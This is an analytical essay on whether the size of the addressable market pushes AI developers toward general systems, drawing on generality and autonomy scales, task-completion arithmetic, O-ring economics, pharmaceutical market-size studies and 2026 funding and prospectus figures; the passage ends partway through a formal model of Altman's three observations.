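# Does the size of the market push AI development toward general systems?

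## The argument and the terms it needs

A company that develops artificial intelligence can build a system that does a single job, such as reading X-rays or playing Go, or one that does many, such as drafting contracts, writing software and answering medical questions. The best-known developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, sell broad systems. A common explanation is that a system that can do more kinds of work has more possible customers. The prospect of those customers attracts investment, which pays for better systems that can do still more kinds of work. If this is right, the market pushes AI development toward general systems, and anyone who prefers narrower ones has to work against that pressure.

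The explanation joins four claims, and any of them could be false while the others hold:

1. The market link: greater generality enlarges the addressable market, meaning the yearly revenue a seller would have if it won every possible customer for what its product can do.
2. The investment link: a larger addressable market draws more investment.
3. The capability link: more investment makes systems more capable.
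4. The breadth link: the added capability takes the form of new kinds of work, instead of greater skill in one field.

The breadth link completes the feedback loop. Without it, investment would produce better and better specialized systems, but the market for each would not grow beyond its field.

The loop strength of the whole circle is the percentage by which next period's investment rises when this period's investment rises by one percent. If each of the four links also has a strength, measured as the percentage response to a one percent change, then loop strength is the product of the four, and one weak link lowers it however strong the others are. At a loop strength of 0.5, an extra one percent of investment this year brings an extra half percent next year and a quarter of a percent the year after, and the effect dies away. The effect sustains itself only if loop strength is one or more.

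### Breadth, skill and independence

People who call an AI system "more advanced" may mean that it is more general, more capable, or more autonomous. Generality is the breadth of tasks that one system can do competently. Capability level is how well a system does a given task, and how hard a task it can complete. Autonomy is how far a system acts without a person directing or approving each step.

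Real systems can be high on one of these and low on the others. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of Anthony Aguirre's 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, gives an example for each. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous because nobody approves each bid, but it does nothing else and doesn't need much skill. A small language model is general because it can attempt poems, translations and summaries, but it does none of them very well and acts only when asked. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is extremely good at Go but can't do anything else.

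Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, put numbers on two of these properties, with scales from 0 to 5. On their generality scale, 1 means a single task, 2 a closely related set of tasks, 3 several domains that call on different mental abilities, 4 most domains of human cognitive work and 5 all of them. On the autonomy scale, a system at 2 needs a person ready to take over at any moment, while a system at 4 handles everything by itself in certain circumstances. They graded four systems, all of them now old:

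| System | Generality | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 1 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 2 | 4 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 |

The Waymo car matters most for the economics. It is narrow, but it can compete for nearly all the work people pay drivers to do because it needs no driver. Its market comes from autonomy. So when a developer's market grows after a new release, it could be a mistake to credit generality, because the growth may have come from greater autonomy.

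Capability level is missing from the table because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not grade it directly. Their closest measure is "goal complexity", on which AlphaGo scores only 2 out of 5 because winning at Go is a single goal, no matter how well the program plays. "Levels of AGI", a framework from Google DeepMind, has a better scale for skill. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, loosely means a system that matches people across most cognitive work.) *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes the framework as separating performance, or depth, from generality, or breadth, with autonomy as a third axis. The performance levels are "emerging", "competent" (50th percentile of skilled adults), "expert" (90th), "virtuoso" (99th) and "superhuman". AlphaGo ranks as a virtuoso narrow system, while the language models of 2024 ranked as emerging general systems because they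 were broad but inconsistent.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the DeepMind framework has only two grades of breadth, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares the two schemes and notes that DeepMind's is based on a minimum standard of performance across tasks, while theirs is based on the number and variety of tasks a system masters. The market argument needs their finer scale because each turn of the cycle adds only some breadth. With only two grades, a programming model that also learns bookkeeping would probably still count as narrow.

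The argument also needs the minimum standard, under which a task counts towards generality only if the system does it competently. For a paying customer, that means well enough to be worth the price. Suppose a model attempts a thousand tasks and meets that standard on two hundred. If it then improves a little at everything, it will meet the standard on some of the other eight hundred, and so become more general without anyone setting out to broaden it. The breadth link may therefore hold almost by definition for a model that is already broad. It is harder to establish when investment is aimed at one field, because the gains may not spill over into others.

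### Models and the products built on them

Developers train general-purpose models, such as Claude, GPT and Gemini, on broad data and sell them for many kinds of work. A specialised model does one task or serves one field, and can do little else. A vertical product is made for one industry or profession and can run on either kind of model.

A vertical product, meaning one built for a single industry, can run on a general-purpose model. For example, a contract-review service that sells only to law firms may send every document to a model that also writes advertising copy and debugs software for other people. Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, describes this trade from the supplier's side. Sarah Friar is chief financial officer of OpenAI, which sells developers and businesses access to its models through an API, a connection that lets one firm's software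 use another firm's model. The contract-review service would be a narrow business and a customer of a broad one. Its profits would be little evidence of whether narrow AI can compete until we knew which model it ran on and how the two businesses split the money.

The line between the two kinds of model is also blurry. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose AI by the variety of tasks it can perform, and adds that developers frequently adapt it to particular domains. It counts AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, as general-purpose because researchers can use it for several other problems, such as finding where small molecules bind. That description is fair for biologists, but it seems wrong for a question about markets. Everyone who might pay for AlphaFold 3 works on molecules, so in market terms it is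 a specialised model with several uses.

### The subtraction test

The subtraction test is a thought experiment about whether generality is valuable in itself or is just a name for a list of skills. Suppose a firm had separate narrow systems that together could do everything developers promise from a general one, including translation, programming and bookkeeping, to the same standard. Would the firm lose anything of value by using them instead of the general system?

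If the firm would lose nothing, a company with a thousand narrow systems could sell into the same market as a company with one general system, and the choice between them would depend on cost. The general system would win only through economies of scope, the savings from producing several things together instead of separately. Some serious proposals favour many systems. Eric Drexler's 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute described very broad capability arising from a collection of AI services, with no single general agent at the centre. Keep the Future Human recommends composite systems in which no component comes close to AGI.

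The most plausible real loss from using a collection of narrow systems instead of a general model is the ability to handle tasks that no developer foresaw. A general model will at least attempt such a task from a plain instruction, while the collection may have no system for it. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) attributes part of the value of advanced AI to this general ability to solve problems, which spares people the effort of solving them. A defender of the narrow collection could reply that "every capability" should include the capability to pick up new tasks. But a system that can pick up new tasks is no longer narrow, so the defender would be conceding the point.

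So the test separates the skills a system already has from its ability to gain new ones. A system with a thousand fixed skills has a larger market when it is sold than a system with a hundred. The second system could later overtake the first, but only if its skills carry over to neighbouring tasks, and from those to more distant ones.

The market argument can hold whether or not generality is valuable in itself. It requires a general system to be the cheaper or quicker way to produce a long list of saleable skills, and costs can be measured.

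### From a question about cost to a pitch to investors

After OpenAI published GPT-3 in 2020, the discussion centred on cost. OpenAI had trained this language model only to predict the next piece of text, yet it did decently on a wide range of language tasks. In principle, one could therefore compare its cost with the total cost of building the best specialised system for each task in a representative set. The comparison would also have to allow for convenience, since GPT-3 took instructions in ordinary English, whereas each specialised system had its own interface to learn. Whichever option delivered the same competence for less would presumably spread. Nobody knew which option that would be, and researchers still found it easier to build a program that played one Atari game well than one that played them all.

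By 2025 the public case rested more on value than on cost. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Three Observations* that the value of intelligence to society rises much faster than intelligence itself, so he saw no reason for exponential growth in investment to stop soon. This loosely covers the market and investment links, but it treats intelligence as a single quantity, so a reader cannot tell whether breadth, skill or autonomy is supposed to bring in the money. Opponents of AGI agreed that the potential market was large. Keep the Future Human's *Executive summary* describes the companies as racing for a large share of the world's $100 trillion in annual output, which they would capture by automating human labour.

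OpenAI then included the circle in its description of its own business. In January 2026 Friar described a "flywheel" in which computing power leads to stronger models, stronger models to wider adoption, adoption to revenue, and revenue to more computing power. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), which Friar wrote in July, describes the cycle in nearly the same terms. Breadth appears mostly as an expectation that the same intelligence will later move into drug discovery, energy systems and financial modelling.

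Friar's cycle runs on revenue that customers have already paid, while stock-market flotations appeal to revenue that a company might collect one day. The Next Web's *Anthropic is expected to pitch investors a $30tn market opportunity* (2026) reports that Anthropic reached its figure by counting the work AI could do instead of what customers spend on software. Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets its core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning that AI systems help to build their successors. Unlike Friar's cycle, this process could go on for some time without any new customers. A company may well be counting on both.

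### What would count against each link

The market link fails if developers add new kinds of work and customers will not pay for them. It also fails, less visibly, if revenue grows but the growth comes from greater skill or autonomy at work the models were already doing. Financial accounts showing that most revenue came from a single activity, such as programming, would suggest this second kind of failure. OpenAI, however, reports that six months after signing up, people use ChatGPT for about twice as many kinds of work as they did at first. This shows that users want breadth, but it is weaker evidence about revenue, because a subscriber on a flat monthly fee pays the same for two kinds of work as for four.

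The rival explanation for the investment link is that investors respond to something other than the size of the possible market, such as present revenue or fear of a competitor. One could test this by comparing companies with similar revenue and growth but different breadth. If investors pay as much for the one-field company as for the general one, they are not paying extra for breadth. Market size can also be a poor guide to profit, since a vast market crowded with near-identical models may leave little profit for any seller.

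The capability link would be doubtful if spending kept rising while results on fixed tests did not improve, or if most of the progress came from cheap ideas. In one case that counts against the link, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning benchmark, rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent after changes to how the surrounding software retained the model's reasoning and managed its context. The model was the same, and it produced only a sixth as much output. Engineers also cost money, so this is stronger evidence against equating capability with computing power than against linking it to investment in general.

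The breadth link has the least direct support in what the companies have published, and it is the easiest to test by experiment. *Economy of Minds* (2026) reports a small trial in which AI agents in a simulated economy competed in auctions for the right to work on financial research questions. The experimenters added a generalist agent with all four available tools, including company-filing search and web search, and kept the specialised agents. The specialists stayed active and often won. The paper's explanation is that the generalist's instructions became broad and cautious because they had to cover everything from tool formatting to checking the arithmetic, while a specialist's could be more focused.

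That is a real disadvantage of breadth, though the evidence comes from one benchmark in one field. The specialists there differed from the generalist in their tools and instructions, which is how a vertical product differs from the general-purpose model inside it. Stronger evidence against the breadth link would be a finding that separately trained specialised models beat general-purpose ones, at lower cost, on most of the work people pay for.

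## How the addressable market grows with capability

Software companies usually measure their market by what customers spend on similar software. An AI developer can start from a much larger sum, because a system that does a person's work competes for that person's pay. Suppose a company pays an accounts clerk $50,000 a year and spends $1,000 a year on the clerk's accounting program. A better program competes for the $1,000, while a system that replaces the clerk competes for the full $51,000.

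Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) used wages in this way when they announced Mechanize, a startup that builds simulated workplaces where AI systems can learn ordinary jobs. They put US wages at about $18 trillion a year and the world's at about $60 trillion, and called the potential market "absurdly large". They also conceded that the models of April 2025 could not serve most of this market because they were unreliable and struggled to carry out long plans.

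Companies preparing to sell shares have since published or planned similar figures. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, claimed an addressable market of $28.5 trillion. Aswath Damodaran, a New York University professor who specialises in valuing companies, said in an interview that AI made up $26 trillion of that total (excessreturnspod, *Full Transcript*). In August 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic would probably put its own market, also measured by work, above $30 trillion (cited in The Standard, *Anthropic expected to tell investors it sees over US$30 trillion*).

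Anthropic's reported market is more than twelve times the combined revenue of the 191 technology companies in the S&P 1500, an index of US shares. Those companies had revenue of $2.4 trillion in the previous year, according to figures The Next Web took from the Journal. Yet Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists the company under industry code 7372, packaged software.

In 2019, Uber estimated its addressable market at $6 trillion by valuing every mile that people travel by private car and public transport worldwide (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’*). That estimate consisted mostly of travel that nobody was buying from taxi firms, just as a wage-based estimate counts work that nobody is buying from software firms.

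More cautious estimates are far lower. *A value investor's framework for AI*, from the Australian fund manager Montgomery Investment Management, gives Damodaran's range as under $1 trillion a year if AI remains a productivity tool in a few industries, to over $10 trillion if it replaces workers broadly across the world. EconoTimes' *McKinsey Models $850 Billion Cut to AI Work Value Under Higher Costs* (2026) reports that the consultancy McKinsey puts the value of AI at $2.52 trillion a year in selected tasks where it is worth its cost. Fortune (2025) reported a Morgan Stanley estimate of $920 billion a year in benefits to S&P 500 companies, equal to 41 percent of what they spend on staff. The McKinsey and Morgan Stanley figures measure gains to the users of AI, not revenue for its sellers.

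Even the starting figure is uncertain, because Damodaran puts US employee compensation at about $13 trillion, $5 trillion less than the Mechanize figure for wages, and neither number comes with a breakdown. But the tenfold difference between the ends of his own range depends mainly on whether customers buy AI as a tool or as a replacement for a worker.

### From single tasks to whole jobs

An AI system sold as a tool can earn money from any task it does well, but one sold as a replacement for a worker has to do the whole job, or so much of it that the employer no longer needs anyone for the rest. The market for replacements can therefore stay small while a system learns most of a job, and then grow quickly as it learns the remainder.

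Suppose every job consists of ten tasks, and a system has the same probability, c, of being able to do each one well enough to be worth paying for. If the ten probabilities are independent, the chance that the system can do all ten is c to the tenth power, which is 11 percent when c is 0.80, 35 percent at 0.90, 60 percent at 0.95 and 90 percent at 0.99. If all jobs paid the same, the system could replace workers in jobs that account for $1.9 trillion of the $18 trillion in US wages when c is 0.80, $6.3 trillion at 0.90 and $16.3 trillion at 0.99.

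A one percent rise in c raises the share of whole jobs by about ten percent. The market link would have a strength of ten when measured against c, enough to make up for considerable weakness elsewhere in the loop. Someone who accepts this arithmetic will expect modest improvements in AI to open enormous markets.

The steep rise depends on assuming that a system's ability to do one task in a job is independent of its ability to do the others, which is unlikely to be true. Jobs differ in how well they suit AI. A system that can do nine tasks in a job done entirely through documents can probably do the tenth, because the tasks use the same skills. In the extreme case, a system can do either every task in a job or none of them. The share of whole jobs it can do then equals c, the share of tasks it can do, and the steep rise disappears.

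In a less extreme, more realistic case, half of all jobs are easy for AI, with a 0.99 probability of success on every task, and only the harder half has room to improve. The table shows the share of jobs that the system could do in full under each assumption.

| Average c | Tasks independent | Half the jobs already easy | All tasks in a job or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% | 46% | 80% |
| 0.90 | 35% | 51% | 90% |
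| 0.95 | 60% | 65% | 95% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 90% | 99% |

When c rises from 0.80 to 0.90, an increase of 12.5 percent, the market more than triples under independence. If half the jobs are already easy, the market grows by only about 12.5 percent, so the strength of the market link over that range is about one instead of ten. Correlation between tasks makes the market start larger but grow more slowly, and the feedback argument depends on growth.

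Difficulty also varies within jobs, and this has the opposite effect. Suppose a system has a 0.99 probability of succeeding at each of nine tasks in a job and a 0.10 probability at the tenth, perhaps calming an angry customer face to face. The average is still 0.90, but the system has only a 9 percent chance of doing the whole job, compared with 35 percent if every task had a probability of 0.90. If a later release raises the hard task to 0.90, the chance of doing the whole job rises to 82 percent.

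The task that holds up the job may require more autonomy rather than more generality. Many employers would find a system far more useful if it could work overnight without anyone checking each step. Waymo's driverless car is a similar gain in autonomy.

### Breadth within a job and across jobs

The market in the ten-task example rises steeply when a system can complete a whole job, which favors breadth within a job. Breadth across unrelated jobs has a weaker effect. If a system that does all of a bookkeeper's work learns to do all of a translator's, its market grows only by the size of the translation market. Going from ten equally paid jobs to eleven enlarges the market by 10 percent.

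In a hypothetical economy of 100 equally paid jobs, each made up of ten tasks that occur in no other job, a system that has learned 800 of the 1,000 tasks at random can do about 11 whole jobs. A system that has learned the same number of tasks one job at a time can do 80. If broad training teaches tasks scattered across many jobs, the resulting system may be very general and still complete few jobs.

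The market for a specialized system can grow as steeply with capability as the market for a general one. If a system handles only insurance claims, and each claim takes ten independent steps, raising its success rate per step from 0.90 to 0.99 raises the share of claims it can settle without help from 35 to 90 percent. A general system that made the same improvement in every field would gain far more in dollars, but the percentage gain would be the same, and the strength of the link between capability and market size is measured in percentages. On this arithmetic, the developer of a successful specialized system has as strong a reason to reinvest as the developer of a general one, at least until the specialized system has captured most of its field.

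Shared tasks favour a general system. Suppose now that five of the ten tasks in each job, such as answering email and searching records, are the same in all 100 jobs, and that the other five are unique to each job. The system must learn ten tasks to do the first job, but only five new ones for each later job. This is an economy of scope, which a general system needs to beat a collection of narrow ones.

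### The tasks left over

The economist Michael Kremer set out the standard theory of work in which every task matters in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993). The name refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after one cheap rubber seal, an O-ring, failed. Kremer gave each task a quality, q, between zero and one, equal to the share of the product's full value that survives the way the worker does that task. The qualities multiply. Leaving out capital, output is:

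output = n × B × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Here n is the number of tasks, with one worker on each, and B is output per worker when every task is done perfectly. The math is similar to the ten-task example, but q measures how well a worker does a task rather than whether a system can do it at all. If ten tasks are each done at a quality of 0.95, the product keeps 60 percent of its value.

Because the qualities multiply, improving one task is worth more when the others are already done well. Raising one task from 0.90 to 0.99 adds about 8 percentage points to the value preserved if the other nine are at 0.99, but only about 1 point if they are at 0.80. Kremer used this to explain why highly skilled people tend to work together and why small differences in skill can go with large differences in pay. It also suggests that the firms with the best staff, presumably among the most attractive customers,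 would lose the most by giving one step to a mediocre AI system. A broad but inconsistent model would sell poorly to them until its skill caught up.

Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, economists at the University of Toronto, apply the theory to AI in *O-Ring Automation*. In their model, a worker divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends the freed time on the others and does them better. The return to automating one task therefore depends on which others the employer has already automated.

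Suppose the worker in the ten-task job starts by giving each task a tenth of the week, and that quality is proportional to time. If a machine takes over one task, each of the other nine gets a ninth of the week, and their combined quality rises by a factor of about 2.6. The employer therefore benefits even if the machine does its task only 39 percent as well as the worker did. But the machine must do better on each additional task it takes over, because the worker has more time for those that remain. Compared with the worker's original quality, it must be slightly better to be worth using on the seventh task, two and a half times as good on the ninth, and ten times as good on the tenth, which would otherwise get the worker's whole week.

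A machine that matched the original worker on all ten tasks would therefore take over six of them and leave four to the worker. These numbers exaggerate the effect, since doubling the time spent on a task seldom doubles its quality. They also leave out the wage, which the employer could save by dismissing the worker and accepting poorer output. But the pattern helps explain why a system might do most of a job for years without replacing many people.

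Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when tasks depend on one another in this way, adding up the automatable share of each job overstates how many workers AI will displace. Partial automation can even raise workers' incomes, because the tasks they keep become more valuable. They also find that employers may automate several tasks at once, so that steady improvement in machines produces sudden jumps in use.

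Wages are therefore the wrong measure of market size as long as the worker stays. An employer who still pays the clerk $50,000 will not pay an AI company another $50,000 merely because its system does six of the clerk's tasks. The employer will pay up to the value of the extra or better output, which could be large but can't be estimated from payroll figures.

### What sellers can collect

Capturable revenue is the part of an addressable market that sellers can collect once competition has lowered prices and buyers have kept part of the gain.

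Suppose a system can replace the accounts clerk and the old accounting program, and costs $5,000 a year to run. A company with the only such system could charge the employer almost $51,000. If two companies have equally good systems, each can win the employer's business by undercutting the other, and the price will move towards $5,000. The employer then keeps about $46,000 of the saving. A wage-based estimate gives the same addressable market in both cases.

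Wages also measure what labour costs now, and AI may change that. Clerks who have to compete with a $5,000 system may accept lower pay or leave the occupation, which would shrink the sum the developer hoped to capture as its product spreads. The estimate can also be too low, because many small shops that could never afford a clerk might pay $5,000 for the system, and today's payroll totals don't include that spending.

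The number of jobs AI would have to do to justify current spending depends heavily on how much of the value AI companies keep. Ivezic (2026), in *Paying for AI Data Centers Takes 250M Jobs. US Has 159M*, calculates that the companies need $2.5 trillion a year in revenue. That corresponds to the work of 25 million people if they earn $100,000 per job, or 250 million if they earn $10,000. *The Economics of AI Scale*, from the bond investor PIMCO, considers a smaller sum of $1.2 trillion. If businesses paid for it entirely out of labour savings, employees' share of US national income would have to fall by four percentage points.

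Fortune (2026) cites an estimate that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are pushing down the price of running AI by 30 to 50 percent a year. At that rate, work that costs a dollar today would cost 13 to 34 cents in three years, and sellers would have to sell three to eight times as much to keep their revenue steady. Damodaran (2026) notes in *The Anthropic IPO Arrives* that Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026 as OpenAI gained market share, computing capacity ran short and some businesses switched to cheaper open models.

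Lower prices make more work worth automating. In the McKinsey analysis, raising the cost of AI by 30 percent reduced its yearly value by 34 percent, from $2.52 trillion to $1.67 trillion, so a fall in cost should increase it. Customers are almost certain to benefit, but the companies that build the models may not if the extra volume doesn't make up for the lower price.

Critics have been scathing about the $30 trillion figure. Nolan quotes Fred Hickey, an investment newsletter editor, who called it absurd because the entire US economy produces $32.5 trillion a year. Gizmodo made the same comparison in the headline of *Anthropic to Tell Investors It Has Potential Revenue*. In his slides for *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!* (2026), Damodaran calls the addressable market a "gaming tool" for founders and bankers, and describes an estimate of $22 trillion for xAI as "more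 hallucination than estimate".

Vested Finance's *Anthropic claims a potential $30T market* gives the usual reply that the $30 trillion figure is a ceiling, not a forecast, though it also describes the figure as closer to a payroll than a market. According to a report carried by Euronext, Anthropic forecasts 2028 revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion, less than one percent of the ceiling. Alex Brunicki, a venture capitalist interviewed by Nolan, expects professional investors to build their own forecasts from contracts and planned products, and to treat the $30 trillion figure as something like a mission statement. Brunicki thinks small investors are more likely to take it literally.

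The reply is correct about the definition. Hickey's comparison is weaker than it sounds, because Anthropic could sell to the whole world, whose yearly output is about $120 trillion. Still, by Mechanize's count, $30 trillion is half of all wages worldwide. Reaching that ceiling would mean replacing half of all paid work and charging as much as the workers earn now, with no discount to persuade anyone to switch.

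Double counting is a more serious problem. Anthropic's reported $30 trillion and the $26 trillion for SpaceX's AI business must consist largely of the same wages. Together they come to $56 trillion, nearly the entire world payroll, and that total excludes OpenAI and Google. In an earlier set of slides on overpriced markets, Damodaran says founders and investors habitually point to the whole market's potential and forget that each company will have to share the market's growth with rivals and new entrants.

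The market's push toward general systems depends on how fast revenue grows as a system becomes more general, so an inflated estimate of the total market does not by itself remove it. A company that keeps one percent of every market it enters will double its revenue when its market doubles, even if its prospectus overstates the total. The push weakens if the company's share falls as it expands. This may happen because the leading general-purpose models can do much the same work, so a company entering a new field will often meet the same competitors there. Damodaran expects products built around a client's own data to be harder to displace and to keep their pricing power for longer. Brunicki sees a similar threat to Anthropic from industry-specific models built on cheap open-source systems.

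## From market size to investment, and from investment to capability

A large addressable market affects AI development only if somebody spends money because of it. It is hard to show that market size causes the spending, because successful research also makes the market bigger. Investment in AI and sales of AI have risen together, but they would do so whichever caused the other. The pharmaceutical industry offers a cleaner test, since the number of people who need a drug can change for reasons unrelated to the drug.

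### What drug research shows

Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, used the ageing of the American baby boom. Between 1970 and 2000 the boomers moved from youth into middle age, so the market for drugs that young people take shrank and the market for drugs that middle-aged people take grew. The two economists sorted prescription drugs into 33 categories. From a survey of households in 1996 to 1998, they worked out what share of its income each age group spent on each category. They then held those shares fixed and applied them to every five-year period:

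potential market = sum over age groups of (share of income spent on the category × total income of the age group)

Because the shares never change, a successful new drug can't raise them and make its own market look bigger. Nearly all the change in the measure comes from the size and income of each age group. Acemoglu and Linn compared the measure with the number of drugs the US regulator approved in each category.

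A potential market 1 percent larger led to about 4 percent more new non-generic drugs, and 4 to 6 percent more drugs with an active ingredient new to the United States. Measured against actual sales, the response was roughly proportional, because Acemoglu and Linn found in a second set of data that a 1 percent rise in the potential market went with a rise of about 4 percent in the actual one. The result held when they allowed for federal research funding and for the number of lives each disease cut short. But leaving out antibiotics cut the estimate for non-generic drugs by more than half and made it statistically indistinguishable from zero.

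Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2015), in *Market size and pharmaceutical innovation*, found a much weaker response. By their preferred estimate, 10 percent more expected revenue leads to only 2.3 percent more new drugs, and it takes about $2.5 billion of extra revenue to produce one more drug. They used sales figures from 14 countries to estimate each drug's lifetime revenue. To isolate the market's effect on research, they used changes in population, deaths from each group of diseases, and national income.

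In a 2014 version of the paper, Dubois and colleagues compared their estimate of 0.23 with the earlier study's figure of 4. A fairer comparison is with a figure of about one, because they measured revenue and the 4 refers to potential demand. Some of the remaining fourfold gap may come from the data, since the earlier study covered one country and counted new versions of existing drugs. The two teams also modeled competition differently. Acemoglu and Linn assumed that the best drug of its kind takes the whole market until a better one replaces it. Dubois and colleagues assumed that several drugs share the market, as they usually do, and that each new one pushes prices down.

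Falling prices alone can't explain the low figure, however, because they also reduce revenue. In Dubois and colleagues' model, companies keep entering until profits reach zero, so total research spending rises in step with total revenue. If the number of drugs rises more slowly than revenue, each drug must be costing more to develop. Dubois and colleagues suggest that regulators are demanding more evidence and that companies have already found the easiest drugs. On this reading, the 0.23 combines two links of the argument about AI, from market size to investment and from investment to capability. Investment could rise almost in proportion to market size, while each additional dollar produces fewer new drugs. An earlier study that they cite measured spending directly and found that a 1 percent rise in drug prices raised research spending by 0.58 percent.

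AI seems closer to the second picture of competition than the first. Several companies sell models with similar abilities, and successive gains have required much larger investments.

The effect of market size also depends on the kind of research. Medicare Part D, a US programme that subsidises prescription drugs for elderly and disabled people, enlarged the market for the drugs they use. Another study that Dubois and colleagues cite found 2.8 percent more early clinical trials for each 1 percent of market growth under the programme. But *Market Size and Research* (Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins, 2021) found no causal effect on the earlier stage of biomedical science in the programme's first decade. If AI is similar, a growing market will pay for bigger training runs more readily than for research into new training methods.

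This evidence supports the link between market size and investment, but it doesn't show that broad products have a special advantage, because some large markets are narrow. A company that made only heart drugs would have gained from an ageing population without learning to treat anything else.

### Where the money for AI goes

AI firms received 61 percent of the world's venture capital in 2025, according to the OECD's *AI firms capture 61 percent of global venture capital in 2025* (2026). Crunchbase, a startup funding database, put the share at 80 or 81 percent in the first quarter of 2026, as summarised by Tech Jacks Solutions. International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026) reported that the share was almost two thirds by the third quarter and that more of the money was reaching newer companies.

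These totals include specialised companies, so they overstate how much goes to general-purpose models. In the first quarter of 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion, Anthropic $30 billion and xAI $20 billion. Together they raised a little over 70 percent of all venture money for AI. Waymo, the driverless-car company, raised $16 billion, or about 7 percent. In the third quarter of 2025 the three largest rounds also went to makers of general-purpose models, but their share of AI funding was about 45 percent, based on figures in The Star's *AI venture funding continued to surge in third quarter, data shows* (2025).

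OpenAI and Anthropic received a third of all venture funding in the first nine months of 2026, according to Kommersant's *Мировой венчурный рынок вырос до $698,3 млрд за три квартала 2026 года* (2026), which put the total at $698.3 billion, twice the previous level. Yet the number of deals fell by nearly a quarter, as Dominguez (2026) reports in *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%*.

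The amount a company raises reflects how much it needs as well as how much investors like it. A developer of general-purpose models has to rent or build vast amounts of computing power, which a company that makes synthetic voices does not. Valuations are more informative. Bessemer Venture Partners and Newcomer's *The AI 100* (2026), a ranking of private companies published on 12 November, values Anthropic at $965 billion and OpenAI at $852 billion. Together they make up 52 percent of the list's total value of about $3.5 trillion. Their share would probably be higher if the list covered only AI businesses, because it includes companies such as Stripe, an online payments processor valued at $159 billion.

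The same list shows how much each company is worth for every dollar it has raised.

| Company | Main product | Valuation | Money raised | Value per dollar raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | General-purpose models | $965 billion | $126.8 billion | $7.60 |
| OpenAI | General-purpose models | $852 billion | $186.4 billion | $4.60 |
| Waymo | Driverless cars | $126 billion | $32.1 billion | $3.90 |
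| Anduril | Autonomous defence systems | $90 billion | $11.9 billion | $7.60 |
| Cognition | Software-engineering agent | $48 billion | $3.6 billion | $13.30 |
| ElevenLabs | Synthetic voices | $22 billion | $0.85 billion | $25.90 |

Investors have put far more money into the general companies, but they don't seem to think a dollar achieves more there. Some of the narrower companies look better by this measure, though the comparison is biased in their favor because the list leaves out every narrow startup that failed. It also doesn't match companies by revenue and growth. Still, someone who saw only the first two columns of figures could easily mistake the cost of building general models for an investor preference for generality.

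### Spending ahead of sales

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November, disclosed about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). That is seven times all the money the company has raised, and about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

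Investors and lenders provide money based on the revenue they expect, so the cycle can run for years before the customers arrive. Acemoglu and Linn concluded that pharmaceutical research likewise responds to market changes that companies foresee 10 to 20 years in advance. But their theory also gives companies a reason to wait, because a rival may overtake an early product before there is a market for it. This risk must be greater in AI, where a leading model can lose its place within months. On the other hand, data centres and power supplies take years to build, so a developer that waits for demand will lack the capacity to meet it.

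Spending based on expectations can also collapse. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) compares AI with the telecommunications boom of the 1990s. Capital spending by listed US telecommunications companies rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, then fell to $49 billion in 2002. WorldCom and Global Crossing failed. Demand for digital communication kept growing after the crash, so investors had been right about the technology, but they had misjudged how soon it would make money and who would profit.

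Marciniak notes that profitable technology companies are paying for much of the AI build-out from their own cash, whereas many of the telecommunications firms were new and deep in debt. Marciniak also notes, however, that optical fibre stayed useful long after its first owners went bankrupt, while AI chips lose value quickly. A pause in AI investment would therefore leave less for the next round to build on.

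The feedback argument also applies in reverse. If investors expect less revenue, developers will have less to spend and their models will improve more slowly, which will confirm the lower expectations. Long contracts delay this process, because a company must keep paying for computing power it ordered when expectations were higher, but they also make the eventual shortfall larger.

### Altman's observations as a model

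*Three Observations* contains most of what is needed to describe the circle mathematically. Altman's first observation is that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Every doubling of resources adds the same amount of intelligence, so going from $50 billion to $100 billion adds only as much as going from $1 billion to $2 billion. His second observation is that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year, and that people use much more of it as a result. For example, he says the price per unit of text fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. His third observation, mentioned in the first section, is that value rises much faster than intelligence.

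Leave falling prices aside for the moment and call yearly spending C. The simplest version of the other two observations is:

capability = ln C

value = exp(a × capability) = Cᵃ

The number a measures how sharply value rises with capability. Because the logarithm and the exponential cancel, a is also the percentage by which value rises when spending rises by 1 percent. Doubling spending raises value by 74 percent if a is 0.8 and by 130 percent if a is 1.2. So the diminishing returns in Altman's first observation don't settle whether more spending is worthwhile. A developer can pay twice as much for each small step in capability and still profit if customers value each step enough.

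Now suppose that developers spend part of the value on the next round:

next year's spending = r × Cᵃ

Here r reflects how much of the value sellers collect and how much of that they reinvest. Loop strength is then simply a.

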